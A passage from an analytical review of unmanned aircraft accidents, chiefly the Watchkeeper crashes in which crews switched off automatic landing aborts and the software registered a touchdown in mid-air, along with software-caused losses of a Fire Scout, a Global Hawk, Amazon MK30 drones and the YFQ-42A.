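The Army had lost aircraft in transfers too. Williams, in his review of unmanned aircraft accidents, describes a Hunter that crashed after a maintenance worker switched off its autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The external pilot, who flew the aircraft by sight, did not need the autopilot for takeoff, so he did not notice it was off. He then passed control to a pilot inside the station, who steered by setting the heading, speed and height for the autopilot to follow. That pilot did not expect the autopilot to be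 off, failed to notice the descent, and could not recover the aircraft before it crashed. In another Hunter accident, a pilot taking control during training skipped some checks and missed a switch in the wrong position on the control box.

In the Shadow accident, one aircraft had been damaged in a failed automatic landing, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. Its broken antenna could not receive the command, which stayed in the station's software awaiting an acknowledgement. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent it the waiting command. Its engine stopped and it crashed. Williams counted the accident as both a procedural error, because the crew had not completed the checklist, and a display design problem, because nothing clearly showed them the command's status.

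A system that blocked a transfer until the controls matched would have addressed the cause of the Nogales crash and probably that of the Altair incident. It might also have caught the misplaced switch on the second Hunter's control box. It would not necessarily have helped the first Hunter, because the fault was in the aircraft's state rather than in mismatched controls. The receiving pilot needed a clear sign that the autopilot was off. For the Shadow, matching the controls would still have left the old command in the software. The station needed to cancel that command, or at least show it to the crew, before connecting to another aircraft.

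## The Watchkeeper crashes, 2014 to 2017: automatic landing and its override

An onboard computer controls the Watchkeeper, the British Army's surveillance aircraft, from take-off to landing, and the crew sends it commands such as "land" and "abort". Four Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and March 2017. The first two dived into the ground during automatic landings because their software had wrongly registered that they were already on the runway. In both cases, the crew had switched off the rules for automatically abandoning a landing.

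Watchkeeper has a wingspan of about 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK won the contract in 2005 and led a group of suppliers, including Elbit Systems, the Israeli company whose Hermes 450 was Watchkeeper's forerunner. UAV Tactical Systems, a joint company of Thales UK and Elbit, built the aircraft and supplied civilian crews for flights at West Wales Airport. The fullest public account of how Watchkeeper lands is the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the military investigation of the second crash.

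### How Watchkeeper lands itself

In ordinary flight the aircraft measures its height mainly by air pressure, but landing requires a more exact measurement. A radar beside the runway can track a beacon on the aircraft and send the aircraft steering information, or the aircraft can use satellite navigation alone. Two laser altimeters under the fuselage measure height during the last part of the descent, so that the computer can allow for a runway slightly higher or lower than surveyed.

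| Point in the landing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Connect point, the last waypoint of the route | The flaps go down, the aircraft slows from 65 to about 55 knots, the laser altimeters come on, and the aircraft joins a descent path of 3 degrees |
| Final approach point, at least 1,200 m from touchdown | Staying on the descent path takes priority |
| Underrun point, 500 to 2,000 m from touchdown | The computer uses the laser readings to correct its height |
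| 7 m above the runway | The descent flattens to 1.5 degrees and the aircraft lines up with the runway |
| 1 m above the runway | The "ground touch" window opens, and the software can now register a touchdown |
| On the ground | The tail pushes the nose down to press the nose wheel onto the runway, and a cable catches the aircraft's hook |

On a runway, pushing the nose down is harmless because the nose wheel stops it, and it gives the wheel the grip the aircraft needs to steer. In the air, the same command starts a dive, so the software must correctly detect whether the wheels are on the ground.

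The Hermes 450 had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear that closed under the aircraft's weight. Some of these switches had failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips, which would damage them more often. Thales removed the switch and relied on software that infers touchdown from the aircraft's motion. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose wheel that keeps the radar and high-powered laser from operating on the ground, but the flight computer does not use it to detect a landing.

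The inference works like this. When the main wheels hit the runway they jolt the aircraft upward, and the nose then drops onto its wheel. The software combines the two movements into one number:

touch score = change in vertical acceleration − pitch rate

The software calculates a score by subtracting the pitch rate from the acceleration. The acceleration is in metres per second squared, relative to steady flight, and the pitch rate is in degrees per second, with a falling nose counted as negative. If the score stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registers a touchdown. For example, if the acceleration is 3 and the nose is falling at 5 degrees per second, the score is 3 − (−5) = 8, which is above the threshold.

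The test doesn't require a jolt, however. If the aircraft tips sharply into a descent, the acceleration term might be −3, but a nose falling at 12 degrees a second still gives −3 − (−12) = 9. A strong jolt combined with a falling nose is rare in normal flight, but since a falling nose can be enough without the jolt, avoiding a false result in flight depends largely on the window, which normally confines the test to the last metre.

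After registering a touch, the software checks for a bounce, or "air jump". It registers one if the load on the aircraft falls below about 92% of normal. When the load then rises to slightly more than normal, the software sets the aircraft's status to "on ground". An aircraft that tips into a descent and then steadies can produce this whole sequence without touching a runway.

### The abort rules and what the master override switches off

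The computer abandons a landing, climbs and flies to a go-around point if any of about twenty conditions arises. These include the aircraft straying from its path and the laser altimeters failing or disagreeing. Between the connect point and the underrun point, the computer also aborts if a reading puts the ground too close. A landing times out, and is aborted, if it has not progressed to the free roll along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the touch window opening.

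Crews could switch off many of these rules one at a time before an approach. The labels on two of these overrides were swapped, which the technical documents listed as a known problem, so to suppress a false warning that the ground was too close, the crew had to select "altitude deviation". The time-out had no override of its own.

The master override switches off every automatic abort, including the time-out, so the computer can no longer break off a landing on its own. The crew can still command an abort, which is a veto in the terms of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The computer continues to fly the aircraft and to determine when it has landed, although the override's name suggests that a person is taking control.

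The master override can also change the touch window. If the software detects a fault in the laser altimeters or a disagreement between them after the underrun point, it rejects both and opens the window at 20 metres instead of 1. The window opens higher because height from satellite navigation may be several metres out, and a window that opened too late could miss a real touchdown.

The drawback is that the system has much longer in which to register a false touchdown. At 55 knots in still air, the aircraft descends at about 1.5 metres a second on the 3-degree path and half as fast after it flattens out. It takes a little over a second to descend the last metre, but about 18 seconds to descend the last 20 metres. Any movement in that time that pushes the score above 7 counts as a touchdown, and the time-out can no longer end the landing.

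### WK031, October 2014

WK031 crashed in this way at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014, while a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems was flying it. According to UAS Vision, the crew included two experienced former Royal Air Force pilots, and the weather worsened after the aircraft had flown a circuit at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft came in to land, the crew applied the master override so that it would not turn away. The software rejected the laser altimeters, and the touch window opened at 20 metres (66 feet). Somewhere below that height, the aircraft's movement passed the touch test and the software set the aircraft's status to "on ground". FlightGlobal, summarising the official inquiry, reported that the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up when it "pitched rapidly nose down". It crashed and was written off.

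This happened without a malfunction in the landing logic, which applied every rule as written, including the one that widened the window. The crew wanted to land without a go-around, but the command they used to prevent one also made a false touchdown more likely and removed the protection against it.

### WK006, November 2015

An Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire, on the morning of 2 November 2015. Fog had cut visibility to 150 metres. The flight was practice for a pilot and a payload operator, who works the cameras and radar. Both had finished their conversion course about three weeks earlier. The pilot had 48 hours of live Watchkeeper flying and the payload operator had 47. Their captain, an instructor, had 92.

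The captain and the authorising officer, who approved the flight, accepted the fog because the radar could work through it. They thought that bad weather would show the new graduates how the system worked and let them gain confidence in it. By take-off, the forecasters were withdrawing their earlier prediction of a better afternoon. The captain saw only one of the revised forecasts, a cross-section that looked more favourable than the others.

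When the crew brought the aircraft back, the landing radar beside the runway did not work, so the aircraft had to rely on satellite navigation, which was accepted practice. Cloud still covered the airfield at less than 100 feet, well below the connect point. Following their reference cards, the crew selected the altitude-deviation override to suppress false ground warnings caused by cloud.

At the connect point, the laser altimeters came on and their beams bounced off the cloud just beneath the aircraft. The altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres, although the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The software accepted the readings and opened the touch window. With its ground-proximity rule switched off, the aircraft continued until the window timed out, then aborted. The crew saw the caution "land status timeout".

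The crew sent the "land" command again to make sure the aircraft had received it. The aircraft turned right towards the first waypoint of the landing route, which they had not intended. Six seconds later they aborted by hand. On the second approach the lasers read 0.25 and 0.78 metres. This time the software registered a touchdown and a bounce before the time-out again ended the approach. Less than three minutes later, the crew selected the master override.

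| Time | Event | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 15:45:40 | The crew selects the master override | In the circuit |
| 15:49:46.0 | Connect point: the lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the touch window opens | 362 ft |
| 15:49:47.2 | The software registers a touchdown and then a bounce | |
| 15:49:48.8 | The window times out, but the override prevents an abort | |
| 15:49:49.5 | The software sets the status to "on ground" | 325 ft |
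| 15:50:25.5 | Underrun point: the software rejects both laser altimeters | 136 ft |
| 15:50:46.3 | The aircraft reaches the height for flattening its descent, and the post-landing actions begin | 23 ft |
| 15:50:48.0 | The aircraft hits the runway with its nose 35 degrees down | 0 ft |

Nobody was hurt, but the damage was beyond economic repair.

The movement that passed the touch test was a normal nose-down pitch to join the descent path. The software counts a waypoint as reached when the aircraft is within a certain distance of it, and this distance increases with the aircraft's speed. It counted the connect point as reached when WK006 was still some 300 metres short of it and above the descent path, so the aircraft pitched down at up to 12 degrees a second. This happened just as the false laser readings had opened the window.

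The time-out came 0.7 seconds before the software finally set the status to "on ground". An abort at that moment would have reset the status to "in air", as one had on the second approach. The crew had selected the master override, which removed the last automatic protection against the fault that was causing their aborts.

The aircraft had better information from satellite navigation, which measured its height to well within a metre. It used this height to detect when it was 7 metres above the runway. The status held in the computer contradicted the measurement, but no rule compared the two. On the final approach, the two lasers' readings also differed by 0.6 metres at the connect point. The permitted difference was 0.2 metres, but the software did not record a fault until almost 40 seconds later.

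Even a correct laser reading would have been unlikely at the connect point, which was at a height of about 110 metres. The technical manual gave the lasers' effective range as 1 to 30 metres, and their manufacturer put it at up to 50, with a maximum of 80 over a white surface. The Defence Safety Authority's panel accepted that the lasers might be switched on at the connect point for testing, but did not think it reasonable for an "all weather" system to use their readings to open the touch window so early.

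### What the crew could see and do

After the false touchdown, WK006 flew on for about 57 seconds before it dived. A manual abort at any point before the dive would have reset the status and very probably saved the aircraft, although the problem could have recurred on the next approach. The crew had no reason to press the abort key unless they understood what the screens were showing.

The crew couldn't see the aircraft through the fog. The caution "land status timeout" had appeared on all three approaches, and "air jump" had appeared briefly on the second and third. Someone who knew the landing logic could have worked out the problem from "air jump" alone, because the software reports a bounce only after it has registered contact with the ground, and the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. "Land status timeout" is much less informative. The crew responded to the first timeout caution by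 sending the command again, which suggests that they took it for a communication problem.

The crew were partly right to see the alarm as a nuisance, because the aircraft was near its planned path and not close to the ground. But the alarm was also a sign that the software's assessment of the aircraft's situation was wrong, and overriding the abort did not correct it. The crew distrusted one part of the automation while relying heavily on another part to recognise the runway.

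They were not short of time either. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and flown for less than five. At the average rate of consumption, it could have stayed up for about seven more hours and still kept its landing reserve. The captain reported feeling pressed to land within the crew's duty period, which had about three hours left. The runway slot ended at 16:00, but the airfield expected no other traffic and would probably have extended it.

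Waiting would also have been difficult, because darkness was less than 90 minutes away and the ground team had little practice at recovering the aircraft at night. A short wait would not have cleared the cloud either. An hour after the crash, the base had risen to only about 200 feet, still below the connect point. The crew could have made better use of the spare hours by asking for help. According to the Defence Safety Authority, crews of other military unmanned aircraft, such as the Royal Air Force's Reaper, routinely consult their commanders and the manufacturer before deciding what to do. The WK006 crew discussed the problem only with the authorising officer in the control station, who did not put on a headset and so could not take a full part.

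### What crews learned about the overrides

The reference cards and the technical manual both contained a procedure for landing with cloud at the connect point, and its main step was the altitude-deviation override. Whoever wrote it must have known that cloud could produce false laser readings, since that was the reason for the override. The procedure dealt with the ground-proximity abort that those readings could trigger, but they could still open the touch window.

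The two documents gave different versions of the procedure, and the panel found inconsistencies about when to apply overrides. The aircraft's release to service, the document that sets its permitted uses, contained no formal limits on cloud or visibility for landing. The captain had checked it for weather restrictions that morning. Crews could reasonably conclude that landing in low cloud was normal, because the release set no limit and another document gave them a ready-made procedure. The panel called this "normalisation" and thought it had influenced the decisions to fly and to land.

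This practice began as a workaround for a false alarm, not as disobedience. It became the standard way of landing in fog, and its existence then served as evidence that landing in fog was safe. When the workaround failed to stop the aborts, the next override up was the master override. The time-out had no override of its own, so a crew determined to get past it had no less drastic option.

Thales intended the master override for a narrower purpose. In a March 2015 presentation on WK031, it recommended the command for cases where going round again could increase the risk to life. An aircraft low on fuel near a town might be such a case. WK006 had ample fuel and no failure that threatened its flight, and the panel judged that the crew had selected the override prematurely.

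The flight was partly meant to build the graduates' confidence in poor weather, when the aircraft's laser readings were least reliable, and this may have added to the problem. Training for calibrated trust would have taught them to be less confident about landing in cloud, and what each abort message meant.

### Whether the lessons of WK031 had reached the crew

More than a year separated the two crashes, and the programme's managers had discussed the first at length. Technical notes came out within three weeks of the first crash. In February 2015 the head of the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, issued formal safety advice. The Army resumed flying on 18 March, and Thales gave its presentation on the master override eight days later. In June Thales was still describing possible modifications.

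Much less of this was visible in the control station. The crew's reference cards were dated 2 January 2015, before the safety advice, and in November the software could still falsely register a touchdown in the air. The inquiry into WK031 was also unfinished, and its report, the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out on 12 August 2016, nine months after WK006 crashed.

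Nothing the crew did suggests that they recognised the danger. They tried the master override within three minutes of the second abort, and the panel found no evidence that they formally assessed the risk as they did so. The general lesson of WK031 was that an aircraft under the master override could register a landing in mid-air and then have no automatic way to recover. Their actions suggest that this lesson had not reached them in a form they could use, though they may have heard about the first crash.

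A narrower version of the lesson might not have helped them anyway. The window opened at 20 metres in WK031, because the software had rejected the lasers, but at 110 metres in WK006, because it had accepted them. A crew told only to beware of a false touchdown in the last 20 metres would have had no reason to worry at the connect point.

The authorising officer was perhaps best placed to make the link. He was a civilian who had worked since 2008 for UAV Tactical Systems, whose crew had been flying WK031, and he had 435 hours on Watchkeeper, far more than anyone else involved. But he had missed the Royal Artillery's briefing day for authorising officers, and the panel found no evidence that he had any training for the role beyond a general course.

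Elbit's software specification set out the precise conditions for a false touchdown, down to the number of computer cycles for which a reading had to last. Even the investigators could read it only under the supervision of Thales and UAV Tactical Systems. A crew could not have worked out those conditions from a caution on a screen, and needed others to turn them into a warning such as "do not use the master override when the altimeters are reading cloud".

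### How the inquiry divided the causes

The WK006 panel sorted its findings by how directly they had led to the crash, whereas HFACS sorts causes by organisational level. A "causal" factor led directly to the accident, alone or with other factors. A "contributory" factor made the accident more likely, and an "observation" had no bearing on it but deserved attention.

| Area | Finding | Weight |
|---|---|---|
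| Design | The software used laser readings at the connect point | Causal |
| Design | The landing logic could declare a touchdown in the air | Causal |
| Weather | Cloud lay beneath the aircraft at the connect point | Causal |
| Design and route | The aircraft had to tip its nose down to join the descent path | Contributory |
| Documents | No formal limits covered cloud or visibility during landing | Contributory |
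| Documents and practice | The low-cloud procedure had come to seem normal | Contributory |
| Crew and supervisors | They chose to fly although the forecast showed low cloud | Contributory |
| Training | The authorising officer had no training specific to Watchkeeper | Contributory |
| Supervision | Oversight of flying in the unit was inadequate | Observation |

This rightly puts most of the direct responsibility on the design, since the same crew decisions would have done no harm if the software had checked its touchdown status against its height. The Register also blamed the design in its headline, *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The crew still contributed, because the dive became possible only when they switched off the protections that had aborted the first two approaches.

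The low weight given to supervision is harder to accept. The flying supervisor commanded the battery, the Army unit that flew the aircraft, but was not qualified on Watchkeeper and had no plans to qualify within the required six months. He relied on the captain and the authorising officer to decide whether to launch, and first heard of the trouble when the aircraft crashed. The Defence Safety Authority also examined 11 supervisory and safety posts for which a Watchkeeper qualification was desirable, and found that none of the holders was qualified. A qualified supervisor in contact with the control station might have told the crew to stop and call Thales, so the lack of one was at least a plausible contributor to the crash.

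The panel criticised the new supervisor less than the system around him, and traced many of the failings to the time before he took command. The unit's records were too poor to show whether its crews had flown recently enough, and the WK006 crew did not meet every requirement for recent practice. More flying hours would not necessarily have helped them, since crews learn nothing about what the software does in cloud from a normal landing in clear weather.

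Its first recommendation was to change the software so that it could not declare a touchdown or begin post-landing actions in the air. Others were to review the laser altimeters, advise on planning routes that need no sharp descent at the connect point, and provide qualified flying supervisors, dedicated training for authorising officers, and live weather information in the control station. Only the software change would have removed the hazard. A better route would have made a false touchdown less likely but still possible, and better training would have worked only if a tired or hurried crew remembered it.

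The inquiry also damaged Watchkeeper's reputation as an all-weather aircraft. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reported that the head of the Defence Safety Authority had rejected the all-weather claim, which both the Army and Thales had made.

### WK042 and WK043, 2017

Two more aircraft crashed in early 2017. WK042 came down north of West Wales Airport on 3 February, and the Defence Safety Authority (2019) appointed a panel to investigate twelve days later. WK043 crashed over Cardigan Bay on 24 March.

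The Defence Safety Authority (2019) instructed the WK043 panel to look for significant similarities to the losses of WK031 and WK006, without reinvestigating known problems. It also asked whether the rules for training new crews at West Wales Airport were appropriate and whether people had followed them. The first two crashes had therefore raised questions about software and training that were still open more than two years after the loss of WK031.

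The master override works only during take-off and landing. During the rest of a flight, a crew that sees the aircraft behave strangely can send it a new command, but still can't take the controls by hand. The crew's options then depend even more on knowing how the computer will respond.

The organisations that crews relied on for their manuals, training and safety advice also lacked that knowledge. According to Janes, Lieutenant General Felton wrote in the report on WK043 that the Ministry of Defence and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding of the Watchkeeper system". If they did not fully understand the aircraft, they could not tell crews which of its warnings were safe to override.

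## Crashes traced to software, from Fire Scout to the YFQ-42A

The Watchkeeper crews had switched off some of the computer's protections before their aircraft dived. In four other accidents, between 1999 and 2026, no remote pilot was reported to have given a mistaken command in flight. In each, software acted on a number that was wrong or did not suit the situation.

| Accident | Input | Rule the software applied | Result | Who might have stopped it |
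|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, 6 December 1999 | Two taxi points at different heights | Use 155 knots between points whose heights differ by more than a set amount | The aircraft sped up on the ground and ran off the runway | Planners checking the mission plan |
| Fire Scout, 4 November 2000 | A radar height of 2 feet when the true height was 500 | Shut down the engine after landing | The aircraft fell and was a total loss | Technicians handling or testing the antennas |
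| Two Amazon MK30s, 16 December 2024 | A wrong height after a software update | Cut the motors after landing | The drones fell from 217 and 183 feet | Engineers checking the update before flight |
| YFQ-42A, 6 April 2026 | A wrong figure for weight and centre of gravity | Not published | The aircraft crashed shortly after take-off | Not known |

In the first three cases, the people with the best chance of preventing the crash had finished their work before take-off.

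### Fire Scout: two feet up at 500 feet

The Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that the American defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the US Navy from a small manned helicopter. In November 2000 the first prototype was finishing a 26-minute test flight at China Lake in California. It was hovering at 500 feet over the last point of its route when it received the command to land. Its radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, gave a height of two feet.

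The aircraft descended two feet, to 498, according to Williams. Its measured height was now zero, so the control software registered a landing and shut down the engine. The command to land was correct at that point in the flight, and the crew had no reason to withhold it unless they knew about the false reading.

Flight International reported that a board of company and Navy experts traced the reading to the altimeter's antennas, which company technicians had damaged in San Diego before installing them. A Northrop Grumman vice-president called the damage "hardly noticeable", so technicians might well have missed it in a visual inspection. They might also have missed it in a test with the aircraft parked, because a reading of about two feet would look normal on the ground. To detect the fault, they would have had to test the altimeter at a greater height or simulate one.

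The prototype also lacked the duplicate flight control electronics that the Navy required on production Fire Scouts. The board said this equipment would have prevented the crash. That is credible if the second set had its own altimeter with undamaged antennas, but two computers using the same false height would both have registered a landing. Separate sensors can also fail together if they share a weakness, as Watchkeeper's two laser altimeters did in cloud. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it needs a rule for that case. For a hovering helicopter, the safer choice is usually to keep the engine running.

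Northrop Grumman tightened its quality control after the crash. This makes damaged antennas less likely, but it doesn't prevent false height readings from other causes.

### Global Hawk: a flying speed on a taxiway

Eleven months before the Fire Scout crash, a Global Hawk ended a test flight early because of a problem with the temperature of its electronics and landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California. After it stopped, the crew commanded it to taxi. It accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn, then ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at about $5.3 million.

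The speed came from the mission plan. The planning software had a rule for descents that entered a speed of 155 knots between two consecutive waypoints if their heights differed by more than a set amount. That is about 287 kilometres an hour, close to the take-off speed of a large airliner. The programmers had not expected two points on a taxi route to differ that much in height, but two did, so the software entered 155 knots for that part of the route.

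People had weeks to find the entry. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) quotes the accident board's description of mission planning, which could begin 270 days before a flight. Once the planners had settled the targets, they needed three to five weeks to write and validate the plan, including ten days for validation. But a Global Hawk plan also contained alternative routes for emergencies. The aircraft was following one of these when it landed, and nobody had validated its taxi commands. The accident report also cited a cumbersome planning process, a fast pace of flying and a shortage of trained staff.

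The crew sent the command that set the aircraft moving but did not know what speed it would produce. Williams argues that a crew who can order an aircraft to taxi should be able to see the intended taxi speed. He also cites an analysis by Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force major, who found the Global Hawk's status reports hard to interpret. The reports used hexadecimal, a programmers' number system in which 155 is written 9B. They also showed no trends, so a crew member had to remember earlier values to notice a change.

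The Air Force produced an official report on this accident, dated February 2000. Williams obtained the full text, and the Air Force announced the board's conclusion on 24 April. In *Air Force*, a news report for Inside Defense, Liang (2000) described the cause as a software glitch. Aviation Week reported the Air Force's explanation that the aircraft had been "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at 155 knots. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first draws attention to the programmers, and the second could wrongly suggest that the crew chose the speed.

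### Amazon's MK30: two drones in four minutes

The Fire Scout's failure recurred 24 years later on a much smaller aircraft, Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. The MK30 has six propellers, takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its package from about 13 feet. It flies and lands without a person steering it. In December 2024 Amazon was testing a software upgrade for the drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon.

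*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that one drone dropped its package at a mock house, returned to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from either height reaches the ground in less than four seconds, so even a supervisor with a command for restarting the motors would have had almost no time to use it.

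The NTSB attributed the crash of one of these drones to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power. The quotation is from RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an online copy of the agency's record. In its finding, the NTSB did not mention rain or a missing sensor, which are both prominent in Bloomberg's account.

Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents and three people familiar with the matter, reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that faulty readings from their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, made the software register a landing. According to Bloomberg, the NTSB said the update had made the sensors more prone to faulty readings in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in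 the area that day.

The final report is the better authority on the weather. Since both news accounts rely on NTSB documents, the agency may have revised its view, or one account may be wrong. RecallCheck's copy lists the conditions as good enough for flying by sight, but such conditions can include light rain, so the listing doesn't settle the matter.

Whether it rained matters for judging how Amazon tested the update. If the fault appeared only in rain, engineers could have flown the new software many times in dry weather without finding it. If it was dry, the update gave wrong heights in some other condition, or perhaps in ordinary flight, and a simple test before the drones flew might have revealed the fault. The fault appeared on a closed range, and nobody was hurt.

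### The missing landing switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but noted that engineers often remove parts to save weight and cost. One source also suggested that Amazon removed them because the MK30 drops packages from the air, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens.

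Suppose each sensor has the same small chance p of falsely indicating a landing, and that the three fail independently. The chance that at least two are wrong together is:

chance of a false landing = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is one in 1,000, a drone that relies on a single sensor will register a false landing once in 1,000 approaches. The two-out-of-three rule reduces that to about three in a million.

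The December crashes need a different calculation, because the update seems to have made the height reading wrong on both flights. If the lidar always falsely indicated a landing, the software would register one in mid-air whenever either switch was also stuck in. If each switch has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck, this would happen in about two of every 1,000 approaches. The switches would very probably have kept the motors running on both drones if the MK30 had used them as the MK27 reportedly did.

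Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Kate Kudrna, an Amazon spokesperson, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Her objection is reasonable, since switches can fail too, as some did on Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450. A switch that doesn't close on landing could also leave the propellers turning near people.

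But Amazon's remedy follows the same principle as the old arrangement. Kudrna said the company now used several sensor inputs, so that one faulty lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports a similar statement to the New York Post. This suggests the version that crashed lacked adequate protection against a single wrong height reading, although FAA documents described the MK30 as having "redundancy for critical systems". Kudrna would not say how the new arrangement works, so outsiders can't judge whether its inputs are as independent of each other as a laser and a mechanical switch.

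Amazon paused its commercial deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the software. Its spokesperson told Chain Store Age (2025) that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. The company cited dust around its Phoenix operation, which in very rare cases could make the drone's altitude readings inaccurate. The dust problem and the crashes both concern how the drone measures height, so this explanation does little to separate the pause from the crashes. On 12 March the FAA approved changes to the drone, including its altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April.

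### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent copy of the NTSB's records, gives the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstruction |
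| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:49 | The crane operator feels the first drone hit |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone, at about 200 feet, starts to lose height rapidly |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the two drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. FLYING says it is unclear whether the second drone began descending before or after it hit the crane. The drone was flying east, and contact ended beyond the crane, which suggests that it hit the boom first and then fell.

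Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane raised after the morning scan could stand beside the route for about four hours before anyone looked again. This crane was already on the site during the scan, but it was still folded and not yet an obstacle. The crew might have learned more by asking the builders about their plans for the day than by looking at the roofs.

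The second collision would have been easier to prevent, because that drone took off seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. A rule that stopped all departures when a drone unexpectedly lost contact would have kept it on the ground, provided the company's systems detected the loss within those seven minutes. The NTSB's narrative does not establish when Amazon's staff learned of the first collision.

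It also does not show that software caused the collisions. According to FLYING, the MK30 is designed to land automatically when it encounters an unexpected obstacle, but nothing published so far explains why this did not save either drone. The sensors may have missed a thin lattice boom, or the software may have detected it too late. In August 2026, NTSB Reports still listed a factual report for the second collision, without a probable cause.

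The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American group for private pilots, argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes suggested a "systemic problem". The association had an interest in the question because it was opposing parts of an FAA proposal to expand drone flights, but its inference is reasonable. Both drones relied on the same out-of-date information about the area, so the problem could as easily be in the scanning schedule as in the code.

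On 18 November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. It made an automatic emergency landing with damaged propellers. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB decided the event was too minor to investigate.

### The YFQ-42A: what the company has disclosed

The YFQ-42A is an unmanned combat aircraft that General Atomics, the maker of the Predator B, is developing for the US Air Force to fly alongside piloted aircraft. It first flew in August 2025. One crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. Ryan reports in the AVweb article *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flight tests after safety reviews.

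In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the aircraft, said the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot that the company had designed for the prototype.

Weight determines how fast an aircraft must fly to stay up. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed it needs grows with the square root of its weight:

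speed needed = constant × √weight

If the autopilot calculates a weight 10% below the true one, it will choose a speed about 5% too low. At that speed and the planned wing angle, the aircraft has only 90% of the lift it needs. The autopilot can raise the nose to get more, but only until the wing stalls. This example is only illustrative, since General Atomics has not disclosed whether the weight calculated before the crash was too high or too low.

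If an aircraft's centre of gravity, the point at which it balances, is farther back than calculated, the aircraft is less stable in pitch, and a given movement of its control surfaces can raise or lower the nose more than the autopilot is programmed for. Errors in the centre of gravity are most dangerous soon after take-off, when the aircraft is slow, heavy with fuel and too low to recover.

Everything published about the cause comes from the company. Neither news report cites an official investigation, and no official report appears to be public. The company's explanation is plausible, and the company accepts a fault in its own product. But the explanation leaves out facts that an investigator would need before assigning responsibility. The error belongs to the people who wrote or checked the software if it used the wrong formula, but the autopilot may have calculated correctly if somebody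 on the ground entered the wrong fuel load. The explanation also doesn't cover whether a remote pilot received a warning or could have taken over.

The Air Force, by contrast, announced its board's conclusion about the Global Hawk less than five months after the accident, and Williams could later check the news accounts against the report. Until a similar conclusion or report appears for the YFQ-42A, the autopilot fault is the manufacturer's finding about its own aircraft.

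### Does "performed as designed" clear anyone?

The Fire Scout's accident board said that the aircraft's control system had performed as designed when it shut down the engine. Williams used the same phrase about the Global Hawk's planning software in 2006, although in 2004 he had called the 155-knot entry a "software bug".

He could defend both descriptions, because they compare the software with different things. It performed as designed if its design was the written rule to enter 155 knots between points at different heights, but it failed if its purpose was to give the aircraft a suitable speed for every stretch of the route. Programmers normally check code against written requirements, so "performed as designed" rules out a coding error that departs from those requirements, but not a flaw in the requirements themselves.

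The phrase therefore doesn't show that the designers were blameless. That depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen and how hard it would have been to guard against it. The Global Hawk case gives some support to Williams's view that engineers cannot foresee everything, because it would have taken some imagination to see that a rule about descending through the air would one day apply to a sloping taxi route.

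However, designers can often prevent a bad result without predicting its cause. An upper limit on taxi speed would have blocked the 155-knot entry, whether it came from sloping ground, a typing mistake or a fault nobody had thought of. Landing software could refuse to stop an engine if a second measurement, such as air pressure or satellite navigation, showed the aircraft was still hundreds of feet up. Watchkeeper's landing logic had no such check.

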